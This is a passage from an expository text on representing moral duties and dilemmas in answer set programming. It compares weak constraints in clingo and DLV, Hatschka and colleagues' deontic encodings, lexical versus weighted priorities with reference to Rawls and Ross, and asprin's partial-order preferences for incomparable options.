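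> C_l(S′) < C_l(S), and C_k(S′) = C_k(S) at every level k above l.

An answer set is optimal if no other answer set beats it. *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026) describes a recent solver that uses the same definition. The three answer sets of the base program have these costs:

| Answer set | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| { } | 1 | 1 |
| {do(meet)} | 1 | 0 |
| {do(help)} | 0 | 1 |

Going to the hospital ranks first because it is the only option without a penalty at level 2, so the broken promise does not affect the result. If the hospital were out of reach, the other two answer sets would tie at level 2, and dinner would rank first because of its lower penalty at level 1.

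Every program that has an answer set also has an optimal one, so a duty written as a weak constraint cannot leave anyone without advice. The gambler who cannot pay a debt now gets an answer set with a penalty of 1. When the duties don't conflict, weak constraints behave like hard ones. According to Potassco, if no weight is negative and the program still has an answer set after all its weak constraints are made hard, that answer set is optimal and has a penalty of 0.

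### Two failures for the price of one

If neither duty has priority, the programmer might put both at level 1 with a weight of 1. Staying at home breaks both duties, so its total penalty should be 2, but clingo calculates it as 1.

For every violated weak constraint, the solver records the weight, the level and any further terms in the brackets. These records form a set, and a set contains each element only once. Both duties produce the record "weight 1, level 1", so breaking both costs no more than breaking one. All three answer sets are then optimal, including the one in which the parent neglects everybody. The remedy is to add a distinguishing term to each constraint:

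```
:~ not do(help). [1@1,help]
:~ not do(meet). [1@1,meet]
```

| Answer set | Cost without terms | Cost with terms |
|---|---|---|
| { } | 1 | 2 |
| {do(meet)} | 1 | 1 |
| {do(help)} | 1 | 1 |

With the terms, staying at home is not optimal, and the other two answer sets are. The terms are also easy to forget in a general rule such as `:~ duty(D), not do(D). [1@1,D]`. Without the final `D`, breaking twenty promises incurs the same penalty as breaking one.

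By design, the program counts equal penalties with the same label only once. Potassco's *How do optimization statements work?* (2016) gives an example with four penalties of 2, 2, 1 and 2, in which the first two have the same label. An answer set that incurs all four has a total penalty of 5, not 7. This is useful when two rules describe one failure. A programmer might penalise the parent both for being absent at eight o'clock and for not turning up at all, and a shared label would prevent the program from counting one broken promise twice.

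DLV, an older solver, counts violations differently. *NP Datalog* (2009) explains that DLV minimizes the number of violated weak constraints after replacing variables with particular values, and *Using Methods of Declarative Logic Programming for Intelligent Information Agents* describes the same counting method in the 2000 proposal by Buccafurri and colleagues. In DLV, staying at home has a penalty of 2 even without the extra terms. The same weak constraints can therefore produce different moral advice in the two systems.

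### The common core of Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter

The most detailed method for ranking duties in this way was written for DLV. Hatschka and colleagues start every program with the same eleven rules, which they call the common core. In DLV's notation, `v` means "or" and a colon separates the weight from the level:

```
O(X) v -O(X) :- act(X).
F(X) v -F(X) :- act(X).
Do(X) v -Do(X) :- act(X).
-Dia(X) :- -Do(X), act(X).
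:- O(X), -Dia(X).
:- Do(X), -Dia(X).
:- O(X), F(X).
:- F(X), Do(X).
Happens(X) :- Do(X).
:~ O(X). [1:1]
:~ F(X). [1:1]
```

The first three rules make the solver guess, for each action on the list, whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent does it. `Dia` is short for "diamond", the symbol for possibility in modal logic. The atom `-Dia(X)` means that the action is not an option, either because the agent cannot do it or because the agent has decided against it. The four hard constraints then discard the guesses that make no sense, such as an action that is both obligatory and forbidden. For a single action, four combinations remain:

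| Obligatory | Forbidden | Done | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 0 |
| no | no | no | 0 |

In this table, the agent does everything obligatory and nothing forbidden, which is unusual for a program about duties that people may have to break. Hatschka explains that an action is obligatory only if doing it is the best way to act under all the norms together, and that less important obligations lapse when they conflict with more important ones. `O` therefore marks what the agent should do after weighing all the duties, rather than a duty that goes into the weighing.

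The duties themselves enter as weak constraints that charge an answer set for *lacking* a verdict. "You ought to assist your neighbours" becomes:

```
:~ -O(assist). [1:2]
```

An answer set can avoid this penalty only by making assistance obligatory, and the core then ensures that the agent assists. The two weak constraints at level 1 penalize each verdict, so an optimal answer set includes a verdict only if this avoids a greater penalty at a higher level. Without these constraints, the solver could declare whistling obligatory, since no other rule prevents it. The duties start at level 2 because a duty with weight 1 at level 1 would have no force: including the verdict would incur the same penalty as omitting it.

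When the thesis first introduces this kind of constraint, it prints `:~ O(assist). [1:2]` without the minus sign. Its later programs and the 2023 paper have the minus sign. One can settle which is right by working out the costs, given here as pairs with level 2 first:

| Answer set | With `-O(assist)` | With `O(assist)` |
|---|---|---|
| obligatory and done | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| forbidden and not done | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
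| neither, and done | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| neither, and not done | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

With the minus sign, the obligation wins. Without it, the winners are the two answer sets with no obligation at all, so the version without the minus sign is a misprint. (The thesis also has a slip in its formal definition of the best answer sets, which swaps two letters and would select the worst ones. The informal description before it is correct.)

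### Six kinds of obligation

Hatschka and colleagues developed their method by working through well-known puzzles of deontic logic. They distinguish six kinds of obligation, whose encodings are shown below with examples filled in. For a prohibition, the programmer writes `F` in place of `O`.

| Kind | Example | Encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Meet your friend. | `:~ -O(meet). [1:2]` |
| Conditional | Wear a suit at a formal event. | `:~ -O(suit), Formal. [1:2]` |
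| Disjunction | Bring dessert or a salad. | `:~ -O(dessert), -O(salad). [1:2]` |
| Conjunction | Exercise and eat more. | `:~ not Health. [1:2]` with `Health :- O(exercise), O(eat).` |
| With an exception | Don't eat with your fingers, unless the dish is asparagus. | `:~ -F(fingers), not Asparagus. [1:2]` |
| Contrary-to-duty | If you miss the meeting, tell your boss. | `:~ -Do(attend), -O(tell). [1:2]` |

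The conditional form deals with the Good Samaritan puzzle. In standard deontic logic, if Jones ought to help Smith, who is being mugged, it follows that Smith ought to be mugged, because helping a mugging victim implies a mugging. In Hatschka's program, the mugging is only a condition in the body of a weak constraint, so the duty to help arises when there is a mugging but doesn't imply a duty to bring one about.

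The conjunction is for duties whose parts make sense only together. For example, eating more is healthy for someone who exercises but unhealthy otherwise. If the person cannot exercise, `Health` cannot hold. Making eating more obligatory would then add a penalty at level 1 without removing any other, so the solver drops that obligation. Hatschka first tried to penalize every way of failing to fulfil a duty, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 weak constraints for a duty with n parts. The extra atom reduces this to one weak constraint and one rule.

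A contrary-to-duty obligation applies when another duty has been broken, and it is easy to confuse with an exception. One puzzle combines the two in three rules: a holiday cottage must have no fence; if it has one anyway, the fence must be white; and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. A white fence where fences are forbidden is still a violation, though a less serious one, while a fence by the sea violates nothing. The programmer must therefore attach the seaside exception to both constraints. Otherwise, owners by the sea would have to paint their fences white even though the fences are permitted.

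### Plato's dilemma in code

For the parent with the dinner date and the sick child, the program adds these lines to the core:

```
Happens(emergency).
act(help).
act(meet).
:- Do(meet), Do(help).
:~ -O(meet). [1:2]
:~ -O(help), Happens(emergency). [1:3]
```

Each action alone allows four combinations, which makes sixteen for the two together. The constraint against doing both removes four of them. Among the twelve answer sets that remain are these five:

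| What the parent does | Verdicts | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps the child | helping is obligatory | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| helps the child | helping is obligatory, dinner is forbidden | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| goes to dinner | dinner is obligatory | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| helps the child | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| stays at home | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is the only optimal answer set. The second row ranks below it at level 1 because the ban on dinner is unnecessary. In the fourth row, the parent does the right thing, but the answer set does not classify it as obligatory, which incurs the same penalty as leaving the child at home.

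The optimal answer set also contains `-O(meet)`, which means that meeting the friend is not obligatory. This is correct about what to do this evening, but the answer set does not show that the parent made a promise and is about to break it. Only a penalty of 1 at level 2 remains, which does not identify the duty it came from. To keep that information, the program still needs separate `duty` and `unfulfilled` atoms.

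### Sartre's dilemma in code

Logicians use the name "Sartre's dilemma" for a barer case than that of the student in occupied France. I have promised Mary to meet her, and I have promised another friend not to meet her. Neither promise has priority, so both go to level 2:

```
:~ -O(m). [1:2]
:~ -F(m). [1:2]
act(m).
```

The next table gives the costs in DLV and in a literal clingo translation that adds no distinguishing terms.

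| Verdict on meeting Mary | DLV | Clingo without terms |
|---|---|---|
| obligatory | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| forbidden | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| neither | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |

DLV returns two optimal answer sets, one for each promise. Hatschka regards this as a strength because, when the program filters another system's actions, as in an experiment with the video game Pac-Man, that system should receive every ethically optimal action and choose among them by its own criteria. In clingo, the literal translation selects the option that breaks both incompatible promises, because it counts the two broken promises as one and the penalty at level 1 then decides the result.

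The common core has the same weakness. Alf Ross, a Danish legal philosopher, noticed that in deontic logic a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. Hatschka's program avoids any duty to burn the letter, because in DLV a second verdict costs an extra 1 at level 1. In a literal translation into clingo, the duty to mail the letter has already incurred that cost, so further verdicts are free. One of the optimal answer sets then declares it obligatory to burn the letter as well. Hatschka and colleagues write that their approach transfers easily to solvers such as clasp, the search engine inside clingo. It does, provided that the programmer adds terms to the core as well as to the duties:

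```
:~ o(X). [1@1,o,X]
:~ f(X). [1@1,f,X]
```

As with the parent's two evenings, the verdicts alone don't show whether duties conflict, even in DLV. Suppose a guest can carry only one dish. If the host asked for dessert *or* a salad, there are two optimal sets of verdicts, one with a duty to bring dessert and one with a duty to bring a salad. The same two sets result if the guest promised dessert to one person and a salad to another. However, the penalties at level 2 differ. The disjunctive duty has a penalty of 0 because either dish fulfils it, while the two promises have a penalty of 1 whichever dish the guest brings.

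### Levels from a priority graph

With two duties, the programmer can set the levels by hand. For longer lists, Hatschka and colleagues compute them from statements that one duty is more important than another:

1. Draw an arrow from each duty to every duty that is less important.
2. Give level 2 to all duties from which no arrow leads away, and remove them from the drawing.
3. Give level 3 to the duties from which no arrow now leads away, remove them too, and continue upwards until no duty is left.

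The arrows must not form a circle, since the procedure would then never reach the duties on it. Hatschka's thesis contains a set of norms for driving on which one can try this out. These are the five duties that it ranks:

| Duty | More important than | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Make way for an ambulance | stopping at red, first aid | 4 |
| Stop at a red light | keeping traffic moving | 3 |
| Give first aid | keeping traffic moving, reporting damage | 3 |
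| Keep traffic moving | – | 2 |
| Drive to the police to report damage | – | 2 |

The procedure gives the same levels that Hatschka chose. In one test, a driver sees a medical emergency while an ambulance is approaching, and the program makes it obligatory to move out of the way. Giving first aid would mean stopping, and the ambulance crew has better training and equipment.

However, the levels rank duties that nobody compared, such as stopping at a red light (level 3) and reporting damage (level 2). Adding a duty at the bottom of the list can also change the order higher up. If the programmer adds a duty to thank other drivers and ranks it below keeping traffic moving, then keeping traffic moving rises to level 3 and outranks reporting damage, although the two were equal before and nobody has changed their mind about either. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes all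 duties comparable, which is a limitation when some duties have no ranking relative to each other.

### Levels against weights

A programmer can also leave all the duties at one level and give the important ones more weight. The two methods differ when several small duties compete with a large one. If taking the child to the hospital is at a higher level than keeping promises to friends, the parent should go no matter how many promises that breaks. If both duties are at the same level, with a weight of 5 for the hospital and 1 for each promise, the parent should still go if that breaks four promises. Breaking five produces a tie, and if going would break six, the parent should keep the promises instead.

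Hatschka and colleagues recommend weights for duties of this second sort. If three small duties together matter as much as one large duty, each small one gets weight k and the large one gets 3k. The thesis warns that ties can also arise by accident. Its example has three duties with weights 3, 2 and 1, where the heaviest is incompatible with each of the others. Suppose the parent also has to return a library book tonight, which is possible before dinner but not on the way to the hospital:

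| Course of action | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (weight 3) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
| Dinner (2) and library (1) | 3 | 2 |

Hatschka concludes that there are two possible outcomes. The costs at level 2 are indeed equal, but the common core also charges 1 for every obligation at level 1. The hospital involves one obligation and the alternative involves two, so the hospital wins outright. Here this happens to be the right answer, but the reason is a bad one, since having fewer obligations does not make an option better. The same happens to the three small duties that were supposed to match the large one exactly, which lose by three obligations to one. A programmer can prevent this by charging only for verdicts that no duty calls for:

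```
:~ O(X), not CalledFor(X). [1:1]
```

The program then needs a fact `CalledFor(x)` for every action x that some active duty requires. With this change, the example has the two outcomes that Hatschka describes.

Large weights can replace levels. If two levels have non-negative whole-number weights, and all the weights at the lower level sum to S, then multiplying every upper-level weight by S + 1 allows both levels to be merged into one without changing the ranking of answer sets. Answer sets that had different upper-level penalties now differ there by at least S + 1, while their lower-level penalties differ by at most S, which is too little to reverse the ranking. If the upper-level penalties are equal, the lower-level ones decide, as before. When each duty has its own level, the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are enough, because each exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones. In the library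 example, changing the hospital's weight from 3 to 4 is sufficient.

Weights can imitate levels only for a fixed list of duties. If the parent also has to buy milk, which has a weight of 1 and is compatible with dinner and the library, the smaller duties add up to 4 and tie with the hospital again. Somebody then has to recalculate the weights, whereas levels need no adjustment. Levels cannot imitate weights, because no arrangement of levels with a weight of 1 for each duty can express that breaking two promises is justified for the hospital but breaking six is not.

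### Rawls's order and Ross's balance

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), called a ranking by levels a lexical order, because it resembles the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. He ranked his own principles of justice this way, with equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then the principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off. A society therefore may not trade away basic liberties for greater wealth, however large the gain. With a lexical order, people do not have to work out how much wealth a liberty is worth. It appeals to programmers for the same reason, since they would otherwise have to invent numerical weights. Rawls did not think such an order could be strictly correct in general, but he regarded it as a useful approximation under certain conditions.

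W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude and not harming others. He called them prima facie duties, meaning that each one counts in favour of an act and makes the act obligatory unless another duty outweighs it. In one of his examples, which is close to the parent's case, someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the appointment to prevent a serious accident. For Ross, the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness.

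This sounds like a sum of weights, and another of Ross's examples shows why levels would not work. Keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. Ross thought that one should keep the promise, but that a much greater difference would justify breaking it. If promises are at a higher level than benefits, no difference can justify breaking the promise, and if they are at a lower level, a single unit is enough. A weight of 200 for the promise, for example, gives the result he wanted in both cases.

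Ross would have objected to the numerical weight, because he held that no general rules exist for estimating how stringent these duties are and that people have to judge each case. In clingo the weight can be a variable, as in `:~ promise(P,W), not kept(P). [W@1,P]`, so a solemn promise can count for more than a casual one. But a rule or person still has to set W before the solver starts, and the judgment Ross considered irreplaceable is made then.

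Ross, like Williams after him, believed that an outweighed duty does not vanish. The weak constraints of Hatschka and colleagues resemble Ross's prima facie duties, but the `O` atoms in their answer sets correspond only to what he called duty proper, the duty left after the weighing. The promise to the friend therefore does not appear in the parent's optimal answer set.

### Lower duties that never count

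One objection to lexical orders is that the lower principles may have nothing to do. They come into play only when the options tie on everything above them, and exact ties can be rare. Suppose the parent can drive straight to the hospital in 30 minutes, or take 31 minutes and stop at the restaurant to explain things to the friend:

```
1 {do(direct); do(detour)} 1.
minutes(direct,30).
minutes(detour,31).
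:~ do(A), minutes(A,M). [M@2,A]
:~ not do(detour). [1@1]
```

The direct route has penalties (30, 1) and the detour has penalties (31, 0), so the parent drives past the restaurant. If the program measured time in seconds, a difference of one second would be enough to override the duty to the friend. That duty could affect the choice only if both routes took exactly the same time.

Rawls argued that a principle can come first only if its demands are limited and people can meet them, as he supposed they could with equal liberty. If the principle of utility came first, there would always be more good to produce, and later principles would never have any effect. The duties in Plato's dilemma satisfy his condition because the parent either helps the child or does not. All the ways of helping tie at the top level, so the lower duties can still affect the choice among them.

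Where the upper principle concerns an amount, a threshold can limit its demands. If any arrival within 45 minutes is soon enough for the child, the first weak constraint becomes:

```
:~ do(A), minutes(A,M), M > 45. [(M-45)@2,A]
```

Both routes now cost 0 at level 2, and the detour wins at level 1. Beyond the threshold, each extra minute counts as before.

A threshold can also help the lower duties from their own side. Some philosophers hold that it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save five but that it may be permissible if enough lives are at stake, a position known as threshold deontology. The corresponding rule for the parent, which assumes that `broken` records each broken promise, would be:

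```
:~ #count { P : broken(P) } >= 100. [1@2,promises]
```

If the duty to the child has a weight of 1 at level 2, 99 broken promises cannot outweigh it. A hundredth adds a penalty of 1 at level 2, so the two options tie at that level, and the penalties at level 1 then favor keeping the promises.

Both kinds of threshold answer the objection, but they introduce a sharp cutoff. If the direct route takes 45 minutes and the detour takes 46, one minute again outweighs the friend, although the difference between 30 and 31 minutes did not count. It is hard to see why the forty-sixth minute, or the hundredth promise, should matter so much more than the one before it. Weights have no such cutoff, but they require an exchange rate between minutes and promises, which a lexical order was supposed to make unnecessary.

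## Ranking whole moral principles and leaving some unranked

A programmer can rank whole moral principles instead of deciding how much one duty counts against another. Each principle, such as the doctrine of double effect, passes or fails every action, and the program needs only the agent's ranking of the principles. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016) built a model of this kind in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*. The agent first works out which actions are possible, which it desires, and which are good or bad under its moral rules. It then uses this information to test each action against the principles, and chooses an action according to its ranking.

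The model needs a ranking because a single principle can leave a choice open. Cointe and colleagues define a dilemma as a choice in which an ethical principle cannot indicate the best option. This is broader than the sense of "moral dilemma" used so far, because it doesn't require a conflict of duties. The donor choosing between two honest charities would also face a dilemma if the principle only forbids giving to frauds.

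### The fugitive in the house

Their first example is a more dangerous version of Constant's case. A fugitive is hiding in someone's house. The pursuer asks the householder where the fugitive is, and threatens to kill the householder for not cooperating. The householder's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and the householder also wants to avoid trouble with the pursuer. There are three principles:

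- **P1:** Do what is possible and has the support of at least one moral rule or desire.
- **P2:** Avoid what at least one moral rule forbids.
- **P3:** Follow the doctrine of double effect.

| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | pass | fail | pass |
| Lie | pass | fail | fail |
| Refuse to answer | pass | pass | pass |

The householder ranks P3 first, P2 second and P1 last. Comparing the actions in that order works like comparing costs level by level. Lying drops out at P3. Telling the truth and refusing both pass P3, but only refusing passes P2, so the householder should refuse. Weak constraints can express the same comparison, with one level for each principle:

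```
1 {do(A) : action(A)} 1.
:~ do(A), not passes(p3,A). [1@3]
:~ do(A), not passes(p2,A). [1@2]
:~ do(A), not passes(p1,A). [1@1]
```

The choice rule picks exactly one action from the list. Refusing has no penalty at any level, while telling the truth has a penalty of 1 at level 2.

Cointe and colleagues note that without this tie-break, telling the truth and refusing would both be the "rightest" actions, and the householder would be in a dilemma. But refusing passes every principle that telling the truth passes, and P2 as well, so it would win under any ranking of the three principles. The dilemma arises only because the method stops at P3 and ignores the rest of the table. It is also debatable whether telling the truth should pass P3, since it gets the fugitive killed, though the threat to the householder's own life may count as a serious enough reason.

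### Robin Hood's eleven options

The second example is a working program about Robin Hood, who can give, steal, court or wait. He wants to court Marian and to steal from the rich, and he considers it moral to be generous to the poor. Paul is the only poor person he knows of. The program checks eleven actions against six principles:

| Actions | Principles they pass |
|---|---|
| Give to Paul | `dutNR`, `dutFst`, `nR` |
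| Steal from Prince John, steal from Peter, court Marian | `desNR`, `nR`, `desFst` |
| Give to Little John, Marian, Prince John or Peter; steal from Little John or Marian; wait | `nR` |

No action passes the sixth principle, `perfAct`, which requires an action to be possible, desired and moral. The other names seem to be abbreviations for duty or desire coming first (`Fst`) or leaving no regret (`NR`). Robin's ranking, from the top, is `perfAct`, `dutNR`, `desNR`, `dutFst`, `nR`, `desFst`. With shorter names, two rules make the selection:

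```
better_exists(P) :- prefers(Q,P), passes(Q,Y).
rightful(P,X) :- passes(P,X), not better_exists(P).
```

The upper rule disqualifies a principle if any action passes a more important one. The lower rule accepts every action that passes a principle that has not been disqualified. No action passes `perfAct`, so the most important principle that any action passes is `dutNR`. Only giving to Paul passes `dutNR`, so that is Robin's one rightful action.

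If we delete the row for Paul, `desNR` becomes the most important principle that any action passes. Stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian all pass it, so all three are rightful. These rules have no tie-break, and in the fugitive case they would accept both telling the truth and refusing. A tie-break would not separate Robin's three remaining actions, because they pass exactly the same principles.

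Robin can also use his verdicts to judge other people. When Little John gives money to Peter, Robin judges this unethical because it is not on his own list of rightful actions. But Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and when Cointe and colleagues replace Robin's beliefs with Little John's, Robin judges the gift ethical. The test is strict because an action passes only if the judge would have selected it. Without the row for Paul, Robin would approve of Little John robbing Peter but would still condemn him for giving Peter money.

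### Constraints first, preferences second

Pereira and Saptawijaya, whose early trolley program Berreby and colleagues criticized, combine prohibitions and rankings in a different order. Their *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics* describes a two-stage method. It uses abduction, a form of reasoning that looks for hypotheses that would explain an observation or achieve a goal. Here the hypotheses are the agent's possible decisions, and each decision, together with its consequences, forms an abductive stable model. The program generates these models with pairs of mutually blocking rules, so they are much like the answer sets of a choice rule.

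In the first stage, a hard constraint discards every model that contains an intentional killing. In the second stage, a preference compares the remaining models by their consequences, such as the number of deaths. This gives the following results for three versions of the trolley problem, in each of which the agent may also stand by:

| Case | Removed by the constraint | Selected by the preference |
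|---|---|---|
| Switch, with one person on the side track | nothing | throwing the switch |
| Footbridge | pushing the man | standing by, the only option left |
| Loop, under double effect | diverting the trolley | standing by, the only option left |
| Loop, under triple effect | nothing | diverting the trolley |

In the loop case, the side track leads back to the five people, and a heavy man on it would stop the trolley with his body. The doctrine of double effect treats his death as a means. The doctrine of triple effect, a refinement of it, distinguishes acting *in order that* he be hit from acting *because* he will be hit, and allows the second. Replacing one doctrine with the other changes only the program's definition of intentional killing.

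Saptawijaya and Pereira relate the two stages to the dual-process model in psychology, which distinguishes a quick emotional aversion to using people from slower reasoning about the greater good. The order of the stages matters morally because saving more lives cannot restore an option that the constraint has removed. A weak constraint at a higher level would select the same options, except that it would still select the least bad one if every option involved an intentional killing.

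### Ties and incomparable options

Robin's three remaining actions tie because they have identical records. Sartre's student also has no best option, but it is hard to believe that fighting the Germans and looking after his mother are exactly as good as each other. The two may instead be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

Weak constraints cannot make two answer sets incomparable, because the solver compares their costs and either one is preferred or they tie. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They add that some systems of norms may call for solutions that are "inherently incomparable", and suggest trying solvers with more sophisticated ways of selecting answer sets.

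The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes this problem from a milder one. Some philosophers call two values incommensurable when we can rank them but cannot say by how much one exceeds the other. Levels handle these cases well because they rank duties without measuring the distance between them. Other philosophers reserve the word for values that nobody can rank at all, which weak constraints cannot handle.

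Philosophers use a small improvement to test whether two options are equal. Joseph Raz's example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, where neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career, with a little more pay for instance, would have to be better than the musical one. That seems wrong, since a small raise does not settle such a choice. The argument runs as follows:

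1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career.
2. A slightly better legal career is still not better than the musical career.
3. If the original careers were equally good, the slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one.
4. So the original careers are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

Ruth Chang accepts this reasoning but denies that it makes the options incomparable. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues that two comparable options can be "on a par", a fourth relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Boot rejects parity and sides with Raz, who takes the argument to show incomparability. On both views, neither option is better than the other and slightly improving one need not change this, which is the important point for choosing among answer sets.

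Another objection to the first step is that someone who doesn't know which career is better would also be unmoved by a small raise, even if one career was better all along. The test therefore rules out a *known* tie, but it cannot distinguish incomparable options from options whose ranking is unknown, so it would not settle the case of Sartre's student.

### The test on the parent's evening

To run the test on the base program, we need an evening on which neither duty clearly prevails. Suppose that the child is well but has an exam tomorrow and needs help with revising, while the friend is moving abroad and tonight is the last chance for dinner. The programmer puts both duties at level 2. The small improvement is that the parent could return a borrowed book at dinner, which goes to level 1:

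```
:~ not do(help). [1@2,help]
:~ not do(meet). [1@2,meet]
returned :- do(meet).
:~ not returned. [1@1,book]
```

Dinner and revision are both optimal without the program's last two lines, but adding those lines leaves only dinner optimal. The book therefore decides between them. That is correct if the two duties are exactly equal, but if they are incomparable, the program gives the book far too much weight.

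The alternative that Hatschka and colleagues suggest by name is asprin, an extension of clingo that lets users define other ways of comparing answer sets. Brewka, Delgrande and colleagues (2015), in *asprin*, introduced it because solvers at the time offered only sums and counts for optimization. One of its ready-made comparisons, `subset`, compares sets of statements without counting their members. To use it for the evening, we keep the base program and the rule for `returned`, and replace the weak constraints with:

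```
#preference(duties,subset){ not do(help); not do(meet); not returned }.
#optimize(duties).
```

One answer set now beats another only if the other leaves undone everything that the first leaves undone, plus at least one more thing.

| The parent | Cost at levels 2 and 1 | Left undone |
|---|---|---|
| stays in alone | (2, 1) | revision, dinner, book |
| goes to dinner | (1, 0) | revision |
| helps with revising | (1, 1) | dinner, book |

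Dinner and revision are each better than doing neither. But neither {revision} nor {dinner, book} is a subset of the other, so both options remain optimal with or without the book. Van Fraassen used the same comparison for his maximal sets of imperatives.

`subset` is not always the better choice. Suppose a sponsor offers to add a small sum to the donor's gift if it goes to the food charity. If the two charities were equally good before, this should break the tie. With one entry for each charity, `subset` leaves them incomparable even with the extra money. The programmer can instead use a single entry that either gift satisfies, plus another for the sponsor's money, and then the food charity ranks higher.

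The two programs for Sophie gave her the same options, but they differ in the same way. If she has a single duty to save one child, both choices fulfil it equally. But if the guard will also let her keep her coat for saving her son, the program with one duty selects saving him. The program with two duties, compared by `subset`, still allows either choice. Most people would find it monstrous to let a coat decide, which counts in favour of the program with two duties. An opponent of dilemmas could reasonably reply that a coat is the wrong kind of reason for choosing between two lives, but then the programmer has to keep the coat out of the comparison.

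### Comparing principles without ranking them

Another comparison in asprin, `pareto`, combines several preferences without ranking them. One answer set beats another if it is at least as good by every preference and strictly better by at least one. If each principle is a separate preference in the fugitive case, `pareto` selects refusing to answer, without anyone having to decide whether double effect matters more than the moral rules.

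If Robin does not rank his six principles, four of his eleven actions remain: giving to Paul, stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian. The last three tie with one another. Giving to Paul is incomparable with each of them, because it passes two principles that they fail and fails two that they pass. A small improvement can break a tie without making incomparable actions comparable. If courting Marian also passed `dutFst`, it would beat both thefts but not giving to Paul, which alone passes `dutNR`. Robin's ranking therefore makes a difference, since it puts duty above desire where `pareto` leaves the matter open.

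The solver lists the four actions as equally optimal, just as it lists dinner and revision, so its output does not show whether options are tied or incomparable. To find out, the user has to compare the optimal answer sets with each other. Options are tied if their records are identical, and incomparable if each record has an advantage over the other.

### Ranking only some of the duties

Leaving everything unranked is no solution either. On the original evening, when the child needs to go to hospital, `subset` treats the hospital and the dinner as incomparable and returns both as optimal. The parent's program needs a ranking for this pair of duties, even if other pairs have none. The type `poset`, short for partially ordered set, allows exactly that:

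```
#preference(duties,poset){ do(help); do(meet); do(help) >> do(meet) }.
```

The sign `>>` means "is more important than". *A General Framework for Preferences in Answer Set Programming* (Brewka, Delgrande and colleagues, 2024) says that answer set X beats Y if X satisfies something that Y does not and, for everything that only Y satisfies, only X satisfies something more important. The hospital therefore beats the dinner, but without the last entry, neither would beat the other.

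Using `poset` removes two oddities of the levels that Hatschka and colleagues compute from a priority graph. Stopping at a red light and reporting damage stay unranked because nobody has compared them, and adding a duty at the bottom affects only the comparisons that include it. But the programmer must also list indirect comparisons. If making way for an ambulance matters more than stopping at red, and stopping at red matters more than keeping traffic moving, the library's rules do not derive that making way for the ambulance matters more than keeping traffic moving.

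A partial ranking also lets a large improvement to one option resolve the dilemma. Suppose the parent could deliver urgently needed medicine at the farewell dinner. Under `subset`, helping with the exam would remain optimal, because `subset` gives the medicine no more importance than the book. Under `poset`, the programmer can rank delivering the medicine above helping with the exam, and then only dinner is optimal. But `poset` doesn't add up small advantages, so twenty borrowed books could not outweigh the exam.

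### Ordered disjunction

There is often a second-best way to fulfill a duty. Gerhard Brewka, a co-developer of asprin, proposed a notation for this in *Logic Programming with Ordered Disjunction* (2002). A rule with the head `a × b` means "*a* if possible, otherwise *b*". An answer set satisfies the rule to degree 1 if it contains the first option and to degree 2 if it contains only the second.

On the evening before the exam, the parent could have two such rules. One prefers dinner with the friend to a phone call, and the other prefers helping the child to asking the grandmother to help. Dinner and helping still exclude each other, which leaves three answer sets:

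| Answer set | Duty to the friend | Duty to the child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dinner, grandmother helps | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| phone call, parent helps | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| phone call, grandmother helps | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The bottom row loses under any sensible comparison. The other two answer sets tie if the programmer adds up the degrees, but are incomparable if the programmer compares them duty by duty. *A Logical Characterization of the Preferred Models of Logic Programs* (2021) proposes a comparison by inclusion instead. It marks the preferred options that each answer set had to give up, and prefers one answer set to another if its marked options are a proper subset of the other's.

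Unlike a preference in asprin, an ordered disjunction also generates the options it ranks. This makes it a concise way to express a single duty with fallbacks, but the programmer cannot change the ranking without rewriting the rules that generate the options.

### What partial orders cost in computation

To find an optimal answer set, asprin starts with any answer set and uses the solver to look for a better one. It repeats this until there is none, then returns the last one found. On the parent's evening, it might start with staying in, improve on that with dinner and stop. Like clingo, it would leave out the other solution, helping the child, unless the user asked for all of them. To list them all, asprin must record those it has already found, and in the worst case this record grows exponentially with the size of the program.

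*Complex Optimization in Answer Set Programming* (2011) explains why preferences are hard for a solver. Finding a solution is an NP problem, where the solver searches for something that is easy to check once found. Showing that no better solution exists is a coNP problem, where the solver has to rule out every alternative. Weak constraints need both steps too, but their costs are numbers, so the solver can find the lowest possible cost by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. It can then check whether a duty appears in some optimal answer set by searching for an answer set that has that cost and contains the duty.

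When answer sets are incomparable, there is no single lowest penalty. Any candidate that contains the duty may be optimal, so the solver has to check separately for each one that no other answer set is better. Brewka and colleagues prove that for programs without "or" in their rule heads, deciding whether a statement holds in some optimal answer set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even when comparing two given answer sets is easy. Computer scientists generally believe that some problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ are harder than any in NP.

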